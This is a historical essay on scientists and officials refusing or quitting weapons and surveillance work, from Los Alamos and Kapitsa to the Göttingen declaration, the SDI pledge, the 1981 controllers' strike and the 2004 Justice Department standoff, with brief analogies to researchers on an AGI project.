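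Wartime conditions may partly explain why even Szilard, who was bold and had once favoured a pact to refuse, asked only for signatures and made no threat. Young men who stopped work would have faced the draft, the Army was already looking for grounds to prosecute Szilard, and most Americans would have seen a strike during a war with Japan as treason. The scientists' own opinions also held them back. Most of those who voted in Chicago were prepared to see the bomb used if a demonstration failed, so they broadly agreed with the government and it did not need to coerce them.

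The petition's failure as voice is clearer. Everyone who carried it towards the president disagreed with it or worked for someone who did, and any of them could delay it. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, objected to an attack without warning. He left his post on 1 July and, unlike the petitioners, got a meeting with Truman. He argued there that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully, and did not change the plan. Bard probably owed the meeting more to his rank than to his resignation.

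Wartime controls ended after Japan surrendered, and many scientists then left. Truslow and Smith (1961) record in *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* that senior staff returned to their universities, while the Army discharged some 1,600 enlisted men whom the laboratory had to replace. A water shortage in the first winter after the war led others to leave sooner. The laboratory's managers introduced a new salary scale. They also had to offer a premium to recruit staff for the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini in the Pacific, which were unpopular with scientists.

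Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director in October 1945, wanted a permanent staff. To make employees choose between staying and leaving, the laboratory announced that it would stop paying the fares of those who went home. Truslow and Smith wrote that those who stayed "were by that act committed to working for the success of ...". They continued designing atomic weapons, and most of the scientists with the strongest doubts were no longer there to object.

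## Refusals to do weapons work during the Cold War

During the Cold War some scientists left a weapons project, declined to join one, or publicly promised to stay out, which the Chicago petitioners of 1945 had not done. Their refusals did little to slow the work. The Soviet Union tested its atomic bomb in 1949, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952. West Germany built no nuclear weapons, but it had already promised its allies it would not before its physicists spoke up. The United States never built the missile shield that thousands of academics boycotted in the 1980s, but the programme did not run short of researchers.

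### Kapitsa and the Soviet bomb

In August 1945 Stalin set up a Special Committee to build a Soviet atomic bomb and made Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, its chairman. According to Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021), only two scientists sat on it: Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work, and Pyotr Kapitsa. Kapitsa, a low-temperature physicist, had worked in Cambridge until 1934, when the Soviet government refused to let him return there after a visit home. He was used to writing frankly to Soviet leaders, and his letters had helped to get the physicist Lev Landau out of prison in 1939.

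Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin about Beria in October 1945 and again, at length, in November. He complained that Beria treated scientists as subordinates, and compared him to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought the Soviet Union should look for a cheaper way to make a bomb instead of repeating all the American work. He asked to leave the project and wanted Stalin to show Beria the letter. Stalin let him leave in December.

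Many people in the West later believed that Kapitsa had refused to work on the bomb, a belief mentioned in a New York Review of Books review of his published letters. In his letters of 1945, he gave the way Beria ran the project as his reason for leaving, and did not say that it was wrong to build the weapon. He might well have stayed if Stalin had put someone else in charge.

Stalin's circle soon began to doubt Kapitsa's loyalty. At a Kremlin meeting on 25 January 1946 with Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, someone questioned how useful Kapitsa's work was, and whether he and three other physicists were working for the good of the country, according to notes Kurchatov took there. In August the government dismissed Kapitsa from the institute he directed in Moscow, officially over his work on industrial oxygen, and confined him to his country house. His son told PBS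 that Kapitsa spent seven years there, doing research in an improvised laboratory. Others who crossed Beria fared much worse, and the son, who described his father and Beria as rivals, thought Stalin had given his father some protection.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost exactly four years after Stalin created the committee. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes that bomb as basically a copy of the American plutonium bomb, built from plans that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. Because the project had a proven design, it needed uranium, reactors and engineers more than it needed another brilliant physicist with his own ideas. Kurchatov, who led the work, also stayed.

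We can therefore learn little from Kapitsa's case about what a group of Soviet physicists could have achieved by leaving together. They had little chance to try, since they knew that the police had arrested and shot colleagues in the 1930s. Landau did calculations for the Soviet weapons and stopped once Stalin had died.

### Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test alarmed officials in Washington, and Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb since 1942, now found powerful allies. The weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen, and physicists expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead, and many physicists then had to choose whether to help.

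Los Alamos was already short of theorists. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1989) recalled that the laboratory's Theoretical Division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in the postwar exodus of 1946. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* reports a former weapon designer's view that the shortage delayed a series of atomic tests from 1947 to 1948. So Teller would have had trouble finding staff in 1949 even if nobody had objected to the hydrogen bomb.

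Teller went to see Enrico Fermi first. In an interview for Web of Stories, he remembered Fermi saying that he hoped the bomb would fail and that he would not help build it. Teller next asked Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division during the war. Teller remembered Bethe saying yes. Bethe remembered having grave misgivings, and after talking to his friend Victor Weisskopf, another Los Alamos physicist, he told Teller that he would not come.

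The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had taken over nuclear weapons from the Army in 1947, and Los Alamos now worked for it. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had meanwhile opposed an all-out effort. In a minority statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further than the others and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

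*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses letters and cables from the period to reconstruct what happened to the recruiting drive. In February 1950 Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that it was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" to develop the hydrogen bomb. He said he would take no part in any discussion of it, though he might reconsider if war broke out. That month, Bethe and eleven other prominent physicists published a statement that asked the United States to promise never to use the bomb first, but did not ask anyone to refuse to build it.

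In March, Teller published an appeal, "Back to the Laboratories". He argued that scientists should find out how nature works and leave the decision about a bomb to the American people and their representatives. The response disappointed him. Bradbury reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'", and that Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come as things stood but might if Harvard's president, James Conant, indicated that he should consider it. Universities also did not want to release their best people.

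Secrecy made recruiting harder, as it had when Oppenheimer was trying to staff Los Alamos in 1943. Bradbury asked the AEC to tell physicists the real state of the project, because he thought more of them would come if they knew that the bomb still needed scientific ideas and not just engineering. He also wanted the advisory committee's members to support the project whatever they felt about it, and complained that Oppenheimer had so far been "neutral".

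Physicists stayed away for various reasons. One who joined the project in 1950, aged 24, wrote in a memoir posted by the National Security Archive that very few of his elders wanted to return to war work. Some felt they had done their share, some preferred teaching and research, and others thought the hydrogen bomb unimportant or odious. Counting every physicist who stayed away would therefore overstate how many refused on principle.

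John Wheeler of Princeton was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC approached him, and he did not want to go. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. Wheeler left for Los Alamos. By the end of 1950 he was so frustrated by the shortage of theorists that he arranged to open a branch of the project at Princeton. "I have decided to take the work to the men," he wrote. Many still refused the work. He told Feynman, his former student, that he put the chance of war by September 1951 at 40 per cent or more and that Feynman could make a bigger difference at Princeton than anywhere else, but Feynman declined again.

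Refusing did these physicists little harm at the time. They had secure university posts, which the laboratory wanted them to leave, and in 1950 the government was not going to draft professors in their forties. Bethe kept his job at Cornell and could still visit Los Alamos. Kapitsa had no such independence, because the state ran both the bomb project and his institute.

### Why Bethe returned

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Truman sent ground troops within days. That summer Bethe agreed to consult on the hydrogen bomb. He testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing four years later that he had mainly hoped to prove the weapon impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). A convincing proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too, and he thought this would have made the United States safer than having the bomb.

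Bethe gave up that hope in the spring of 1951. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had an idea that Teller developed into a workable design. In this design, X-rays from an atomic bomb compress the hydrogen fuel as well as heating it. Bethe concluded that the United States should build the weapon before anyone else did. He joined the effort and was at Los Alamos in early 1952, when the designers ran into serious theoretical problems.

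His refusal had lasted only a few months. He had refused partly because there was no war and partly because the Soviet Union had no obvious way to make the bomb. Within about a year and a half, neither reason held, and the government did not have to offer him anything. The same might happen on an AGI project whose researchers refuse to continue unless a rival is close behind, because the president who wants them back also controls the intelligence about the rival.

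### Whether the refusals delayed the weapon

Teller and Bethe disagreed at the 1954 hearing about whether a lack of scientists had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller said that if Oppenheimer had lent the project his moral support in 1945, many people would have stayed at Los Alamos and the United States would have had the bomb "just about 4 years earlier". Bethe said there had been no delay, because nobody had a sound design to work on from January 1950 until early 1951 and more people would not have sped up the work.

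His written account gives the technical reasons. A hydrogen bomb needed a workable idea, a team, much better atomic bombs to ignite it, and fast computers. The team was growing anyway, from 22 theorists to 35 during 1950. But Ulam found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong and that the original design would need a vast amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. He and Fermi found further problems that summer. The computers were not ready until 1951 and 1952. When Bethe visited Los Alamos around 1 April 1950 and defended the advisory committee's opposition, he met "almost universal hostility" from a staff already working at full speed.

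Both men had reasons to favor their own version. Bethe was defending his friend and his old laboratory, and if nobody's absence had mattered, his own had done no harm. Teller had been wrong about the original design, and a shortage of people was a more flattering explanation for the slow progress than his own mistakes. The documents from 1950 show that Bradbury wanted more theorists and could not get them. With a few more, the laboratory might have found the flaw sooner. But most of them would have worked on a design that could not succeed, and Ulam had his idea while studying ordinary atomic bombs. The refusals probably delayed the work by months at most. After Teller and Ulam reported the new idea in March 1951, Los Alamos built and exploded a test device in less than twenty months.

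Teller had left by then. In September 1951 Los Alamos urged him to take charge of the theoretical work for that test, but he wanted an earlier date and different colleagues, and walked out. According to Bethe, the test took place on schedule and was a complete success. Teller had contributed more ideas to the project than anyone else, but by the time he left, others could carry out the plan without him.

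Teller still got much of what he wanted. He campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, and the AEC opened one at Livermore, California, in July 1952, although its chairman had opposed it. Senior Air Force officials and members of Congress also wanted more weapons research, while physicists who refused to work on the bomb had far less support in Washington.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Several supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought Oppenheimer was discouraging other scientists from working on it, though he did not publicly refuse to work on it himself. In April 1952 the chemist Kenneth Pitzer, a former research director of the AEC, told the FBI that Oppenheimer had been "instrumental in persuading other outstanding scientists not to work on this project". Teller told the FBI he hoped the government would remove Oppenheimer from all military work. He asked the bureau to keep part of what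 he said from other scientists, because his position would become untenable if they knew. Four scientists wrote to Truman to oppose another term for Oppenheimer on the advisory committee. One was Farrington Daniels, who had run the poll of Chicago scientists in 1945. Truman let Oppenheimer's term lapse that summer.

Oppenheimer remained a consultant with a security clearance. Lewis Strauss, a strong advocate of the hydrogen bomb, became chairman of the AEC in July 1953 and sent for Oppenheimer's security file soon after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August. In November a former congressional aide accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, and in December the AEC suspended his clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed the AEC's letter of charges. Most of the letter concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and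 relatives before and during the war, but it also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision, and repeated Pitzer's charge about other scientists almost word for word.

The evidence on that charge is mixed. Oppenheimer gave Wheeler what Wheeler called "fatherly" advice on setting up the Princeton branch. Bethe testified that Oppenheimer had refused to discuss policy with him after the president's decision, because Truman had told the committee not to. Yet in a letter dated two weeks after the decision, which Galison and Bernstein found in his papers, Bethe told Weisskopf of a long talk with Oppenheimer, who had "emphasized the necessity of keeping the issue alive". The letter makes Bethe's testimony hard to accept as it stands, but it does not show that Oppenheimer told anyone to stay away from Los Alamos.

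The hearing reopened the 1949 dispute over the hydrogen bomb. All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb then, although several other supporters of the bomb spoke in his favor. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but that he himself would "feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands".

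A three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, describing his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as disturbing. On 29 June 1954 the AEC upheld the result four to one. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and denied that it was punishing him for his opinions on the weapon. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have ended his access to secrets by not renewing it.

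Removing Oppenheimer in 1954 did not slow the project, which hardly needed his labour by then, but it took away a critic who could argue from secret information. In 1952 he had helped to write a top-secret study that urged the Air Force to rely less on attacking cities with large bombs. He had also sat on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first hydrogen-bomb test, in the hope of an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. Neither effort succeeded, but officials had to read the arguments. After he lost his clearance in June 1954, he could still lecture and write articles, but he could not see the classified reports, and officials could not legally discuss their contents with him. A researcher who lost a clearance on a secret AGI project would be in the same position, and might be unable even to say which test results had caused the dispute.

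No one can know how many other scientists kept quiet because of the case. Many physicists shunned Teller for years after he testified against Oppenheimer, and Ernest Lawrence, who was also due to give damaging evidence, stayed away partly because he feared offending Oppenheimer's supporters. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision, saying that the AEC had followed a flawed process and broken its own rules.

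### The Göttingen declaration

West Germany began rebuilding its army in 1955, and by 1956 its politicians were openly discussing whether to arm it with short-range nuclear weapons. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* recounts that nuclear physicists who advised the government, including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to stop the plan in private. In early April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told journalists that such weapons were merely an advanced form of artillery. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, treats this blunder as the trigger for what followed.

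On 12 April 1957 eighteen scientists published the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957). They included four Nobel laureates (Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue), and several had worked on Germany's uranium project during the war. The signatories accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for the time being, but thought this unreliable in the long run. They argued that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. They said they would not "take part in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", but would continue to work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

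Adenauer had already promised in 1954 that West Germany would not make atomic weapons on its territory. The promise became part of the Paris agreements, the treaties under which the country regained most of its sovereignty, rearmed and joined NATO. So the eighteen were refusing work that did not exist and that the government could not lawfully have asked them to do in West Germany.

The agreements left other possibilities open. West Germany could acquire aircraft and missiles able to carry nuclear weapons while the United States kept the warheads, which was what Adenauer and his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, had in mind. This arrangement needed trained soldiers and American hardware but hardly any German physicists. West Germany could also have helped to develop weapons abroad. In late 1957 and early 1958 its ministers secretly discussed nuclear cooperation with France and Italy,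 until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended it. The declaration would have covered a joint project, since it ruled out taking part "in any way". Had the talks gone further, the refusal might have mattered, because few other Germans had the knowledge. But de Gaulle acted for French reasons, and there is no sign that the physicists influenced him.

Adenauer reacted angrily at first and then invited some of the scientists to Bonn. After a day of talks on 17 April, the two sides issued a joint statement. The government confirmed that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons of its own, and said it therefore had no reason to ask them to work on such weapons. Adenauer could agree to this without changing his policy. His party won an absolute majority in the election that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with nuclear-capable weapons as part of NATO.

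The signatories suffered little for their stand. Hahn, for instance, remained president of the Max Planck Society, the country's leading research organisation, until 1960. They could also have made a stronger threat. West Germany was starting to build reactors and needed their expertise, so a refusal to work on civil nuclear power until the government dropped its plans for nuclear weapons in the army would have set the country back months or years. Instead, the eighteen promised to continue that work. Perhaps they thought it wrong to withhold a useful technology to put pressure on the government, and many of them had their own research to protect. Their declaration helped start a large public campaign against nuclear arms in 1958, which drew in trade unions, churches and the Social Democrats, but it did not reverse the vote.

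### Parnas resigns from a Star Wars panel

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. Its official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and the press called it "Star Wars". Computers would have to detect thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check the results, all within minutes.

The programme office asked nine scientists to advise it on this software. One was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had advised the US military for over a decade. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that the work paid $1,000 a day, and that Parnas held secret clearances and was still a consultant to the Office of Naval Research. He resigned on 28 June 1985, a few weeks after agreeing to serve,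 and sent the office eight short essays explaining why.

Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under loads in between, because small changes in load have small effects. But one wrong symbol can make software fail completely, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction of them. Programmers normally deal with this by letting people use a system and correcting the errors that appear.

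That method would not work for SDI. Its designers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys that the Soviet Union could deliberately make wrong. The computers would lose sensors and connections during the battle in a pattern nobody could predict. Only a nuclear attack could test the system realistically, and the attack would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. SDI's supporters had suggested remedies including artificial intelligence, programs that write other programs, and mathematical proofs of correctness, but Parnas did not think any of them would solve the problem. A proof, for example, can show that a program meets its specification, but here nobody could know whether the specification was right.

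Other computer scientists disagreed. In a letter in July, a month after Parnas resigned, John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that critics who called the software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy 1985). The panel continued without Parnas and reported in December that the software was feasible if the designers chose a looser structure, in which groups of weapons could fight without close central control. Its remaining members shared some of his worries, however, and sharply criticized the designs that contractors had offered so far.

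Parnas was an adviser and wrote none of SDI's software, so his departure could not delay it. He had more success as a critic. His essays gave reasons that other specialists could check, and his long record of military work made him hard to dismiss as a pacifist. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told a congressional committee in December 1985 that the country could never trust the system. Just over a year later, in the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said he had felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part in a fraud. He lost his fee but kept his professorship. Unlike Oppenheimer, whose arguments had depended on secrets, Parnas could make his whole case from published knowledge about software, so the government could not have silenced him by withdrawing his clearances.

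SDI also lost Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the X-ray laser that helped to inspire the programme. According to The Scientist's *So They Say*, he resigned from Livermore, sold his house, rang the laboratory to say he had the flu and went into hiding. Livermore continued to work on X-ray lasers after he left.

### The pledge to refuse SDI money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised the largest of these refusals. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright wrote the Cornell petition, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman began the one at Illinois. The text, which Physics Today printed in July, committed signatories "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same.

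The pledge avoided some of the problems that had kept the Manhattan Project's scientists apart. Scientists could sign it without leaving their jobs. Signatures were public, and the organisers reported them by department, so a hesitant professor could see how many colleagues had already signed. By October 1985, 42 of the 56 faculty members and senior researchers in physics at Princeton had signed, as had 25 of the 42 mathematicians, according to Papers Past's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

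By May 1986 the organisers had 6,500 signatures, from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported Kogut as saying that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments had signed. That June, Physics Today published the organisers' figures, which showed majorities in 59 physics research departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 science departments.

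James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, replied that the pledge would have no effect because most of the signatories worked in fields that SDI did not need. The programme's spokesman added that in the first months of 1986 the office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had money for only a tenth of them. Both men had reason to play down the boycott, and the number of proposals does not show how good they were. But by the spokesman's figures, the office could pay for about 300 projects, so more than 2,700 of the 3,000 applicants would have had to withdraw before any money went unspent. Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

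Universities were also only a small part of the programme, which spent most of its money at military contractors and government laboratories, where few people had signed. An academic who had never wanted an SDI grant gave up nothing by signing, although the Princeton mathematician Elliott Lieb expected some signatories to suffer for it. At Cornell, opponents of SDI at first wanted the university to ban the research, which would have bound people who had not signed. They backed off, and the university's vice-president for research told Physics Today he believed they had realised that a ban would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent.

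The organisers wanted to influence politicians as well as withhold labour. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to avoid the money could have turned it down quietly instead of signing the petition. Those who signed told Congress and the public that a large share of the country's physicists thought the shield would not work. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, gave this as his reason for taking part. Congress repeatedly voted less money than Reagan requested, and the signatures probably helped sceptical members to defend the cuts, but their influence can't be separated from that of the budget deficit, the failure of several technologies and better relations with Moscow. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that SDI was never built. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, the Clinton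 administration closed the programme office and gave a renamed agency the more modest task of defending against shorter-range missiles.

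## Mass refusal inside the US government: air traffic controllers in 1981 and the Justice Department in 2004

The physicists who turned down SDI money broke no law and kept their jobs. Two groups of federal employees outside science took larger risks and confronted a president directly. In August 1981 more than 11,000 air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed them. In March 2004 about a dozen officials at the Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme, and President George W. Bush changed it within a week.

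### The controllers' strike

The controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), had some reason to expect to win. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that in 1970 more than 2,000 PATCO members called in "sick" and nearly halted commercial flying. The union also backed Reagan in the 1980 election. In June 1981 its leaders accepted an offer to raise wages by up to 11 per cent, but the members, who wanted a $10,000 raise, rejected it. By then air travel was a $30 billion business with 14,000 commercial flights a day, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike.

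On 3 August about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. Federal law forbids government employees to strike, and Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. He then dismissed those who stayed out and barred them from working as federal controllers again, according to EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike*. h2g2's *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike* puts the number dismissed at 11,345. The strikers had meant to return to their jobs, but the dismissals turned the strike into a mass departure.

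After the trouble of 1970, the FAA and the airlines had drawn up detailed plans for a strike. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers took over the work. They made up about a third of the old workforce and were prepared to work 60-hour weeks. The FAA gave some flights priority and used computers to limit how many aircraft were in the system at once. According to h2g2, it also adopted traffic management methods that PATCO had requested without success.

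About half the scheduled flights flew in the first two days of the strike. The NTSB found that over the following weeks the system could handle 75 to 83 per cent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike. Its investigators surveyed 45 facilities and concluded that the FAA had kept aircraft flying without compromising any basic procedure.

Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. More than four and a half years after the strike, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (March 1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FAA still had fewer controllers than before and far fewer fully qualified ones. Only 66 per cent of its controllers were fully qualified, against a target of 75 per cent. The auditors also judged that the system had become less safe since the strike. Even so, in a GAO survey in October 1986, over 60 per cent of the workforce and 85 per cent of managers at the largest facilities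 opposed rehiring any of the strikers. When the controllers formed a new union in 1987, it promised never to condone an illegal strike.

Most collective exits fail because people don't leave together, but two-thirds of the controllers walked out together and in public. The strikers lost because the government could run a reduced service without them and was willing to pay for it. A pay rise of $10,000 for every controller would have cost about $170 million a year, while losing a fifth of air traffic for a year could have cost the airlines several billion dollars. The airlines could recover some of that by filling more seats. But airlines and passengers bore most of the loss, and Reagan also had to consider what other federal unions would demand if an illegal strike succeeded.

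### The attorney general's signature

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally required. The NSA collected the content of international calls and emails, and also metadata (records of who contacted whom). Bush renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days, and each time the attorney general signed it to certify that it was lawful. The attorney general's signature was customary, so refusing to sign was weaker than a formal veto.

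The fullest account of what followed is a report by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009). The government released a fuller version in 2015 after The New York Times sued. At first, John Yoo was the only Justice Department lawyer who assessed whether the programme was legal. After he left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reread his opinions. Goldsmith had just taken over the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. Both men eventually concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing.

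The lawyers objected mainly to the bulk collection of internet metadata. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA Inspector General, they could defend the programme's other three kinds of collection but thought the law prohibited this one.

Secrecy made it hard for them to find allies. The White House decided which lawyers could know about the programme. James Comey, the deputy attorney general and second most senior official in the Justice Department, had not been told about it, even though the department was certifying it. In December 2003 Goldsmith asked the White House to allow Comey to be told, but Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, resisted until late January.

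### From refusal to concession, 4 to 19 March 2004

On 4 March Comey explained the problems to John Ashcroft, the attorney general, who agreed with him. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill and went into hospital, and Comey took over his powers. The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March.

On 9 March, at a meeting without the Justice Department, Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the programme without the department's approval. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, replied that he "could have a problem with that". At a White House meeting later that day, Cheney told Comey that refusing to sign would risk "thousands" of lives. Comey was willing to concede that the programme was useful, but he would not certify the disputed part.

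Bush was campaigning for re-election in Ohio on 10 March, according to The Washington Post's *Cheney Shielded Bush From Crisis* (2008). That evening he sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to see Ashcroft, who was in intensive care after surgery the day before. Comey heard they were coming and got there first. Ashcroft set out his objections to the programme and told the visitors that Comey was now the attorney general. They left after about five minutes. Late that night Card told Comey he was worried by reports that many people at the department would resign.

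Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. In the new text, Bush asserted his powers as commander-in-chief. He also tried to authorise some past collection retroactively, according to History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*. Addington asked Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, whether he would carry on without the Justice Department. Hayden consulted his senior staff and agreed. He told the inspectors general that congressional leaders had supported continuing, that the department had approved the programme for two and a half years, and that the NSA's own lawyers thought it legal.

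Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. Comey later named eight other people he believed were ready to resign, and expected much of his own staff to follow. One of the eight, Daniel Levin, gave him a signed resignation letter to use as he saw fit. Ashcroft's chief of staff asked the others to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with them. But James Baker, who was also on Comey's list, told the inspectors general that he had decided to stay. He was a career official with some protection against dismissal, and he wanted to shield the lawyers in his office.

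At about 1.30 in the morning on 12 March, Mueller wrote a letter by hand saying that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme, and would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. A few hours later he and Comey went to the Oval Office for the daily terrorist threat briefing, and Bush took Comey aside. Bush complained that he was hearing of the problems at the last minute, and Comey said the president's staff had known for weeks. Bush asked for time until 6 May to get the law changed, but Comey still refused to sign and warned him that Mueller was about to resign. Bush then saw Mueller, said he did not want him to go, and told him to work with Comey on the legal problems.

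Bush wrote in his memoir that he had learned only that day that Comey was running the department. "I was stunned," he wrote. "Nobody told me" (quoted in Washingtonian, 2010).

The officials put their letters aside, but the White House had not yet agreed to change anything. On 16 March Comey wrote out which activities the department could support. Gonzales rang Mueller to ask whether he would resign if Bush went ahead with the rest, and Mueller said he would have to give it "serious consideration". That evening Gonzales wrote to Comey that the president had settled the legal question for the whole executive branch. Bush gave way the next day, and on 19 March he withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. The NSA stopped collecting it on 26 March.

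### What Bush gave up

The other three kinds of collection continued throughout. Comey had told the FBI on 12 March to keep cooperating with the NSA. Goldsmith had advised him that the president's reading of the law bound everyone in the executive branch, including an acting attorney general. Even the disputed collection ran for fifteen days after Bush renewed it without the department's approval. Ashcroft, back at work, signed the next renewal on 5 May.

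Meanwhile the Justice Department and the NSA looked for a legal way to resume the bulk collection of internet metadata. On 14 July, after an interruption of 110 days, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the presiding judge of the secret court that hears FISA cases, approved it. The NSA Inspector General wrote that her order gave the agency "essentially" the same authority as before, though it specified which data links the agency could use and limited how many people could see the results. The court later found that, from the day of the order, the NSA had broken limits the agency itself had proposed.

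This was a poor result for anyone who wanted the collection to end, but Comey and his colleagues had asked only for a lawful basis for what the NSA did, and they largely got it. Scientists on an AGI project might similarly demand that outside examiners approve a training run before it resumes, and a president could accept that and still expect to finish the model.

### Whether the threat caused the change

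Gonzales told the inspectors general that the prospect of resignations was not the reason for Bush's decision, but said executive privilege prevented him from explaining further. The inspectors general could not interview anyone else at the White House about the decision.

Bush's own account contradicts him. Weiner's *James Comey is the right choice to lead the FBI* quotes the memoir, in which Bush recalled the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon. Bush feared that his administration would implode and that the press would expose secret programmes. In another passage, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he recalled that some advisers told him to "suffer the walkout". He was willing to defend his constitutional powers, he wrote, "But not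 at any cost." A president has little reason to invent a story in which his subordinates made him give way. Gonzales's call to Mueller on 16 March also suggests that the White House was still trying to learn how serious the threat was.

Bush was under other pressure at the same time. On 14 March Kollar-Kotelly learned that the attorney general had not certified the latest renewal. She intended to reject any application for a surveillance warrant that relied on the programme, even indirectly. According to a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, this would have "virtually crippled" warrants in terrorism cases. So refusing to sign threatened to disrupt the government's work even if nobody resigned, which probably made it easier for Bush to concede.

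### Stopping work and causing a scandal

The formula for when a government concedes counted only the delay that departures would cause. The events of 2004 call for another term:

*p* × (*m* × *c* + *s*) > *K*

*s* is the political damage to the president if the staff leave, including hostile news coverage, congressional hearings and lost votes. In 1981 the controllers relied on *m*, the disruption to air traffic, but the FAA's planning kept that disruption bearable. The administration expected *s* to be small because it thought the public would have little sympathy for well-paid federal employees who broke the law for more money.

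In 2004 the officials could barely affect *m*, because the NSA was prepared to carry on without them, but *s* was very large. The attorney general, his deputy and the director of the FBI, all Bush appointees, might have resigned eight months before an election over a programme they thought illegal. Their resignation letters were in their desks, a dozen colleagues were ready to join them, and Comey and Mueller expected a media storm like the one in 1973, according to Washingtonian (2013). The concession, *K*, was small, because three of the four kinds of collection could continue.

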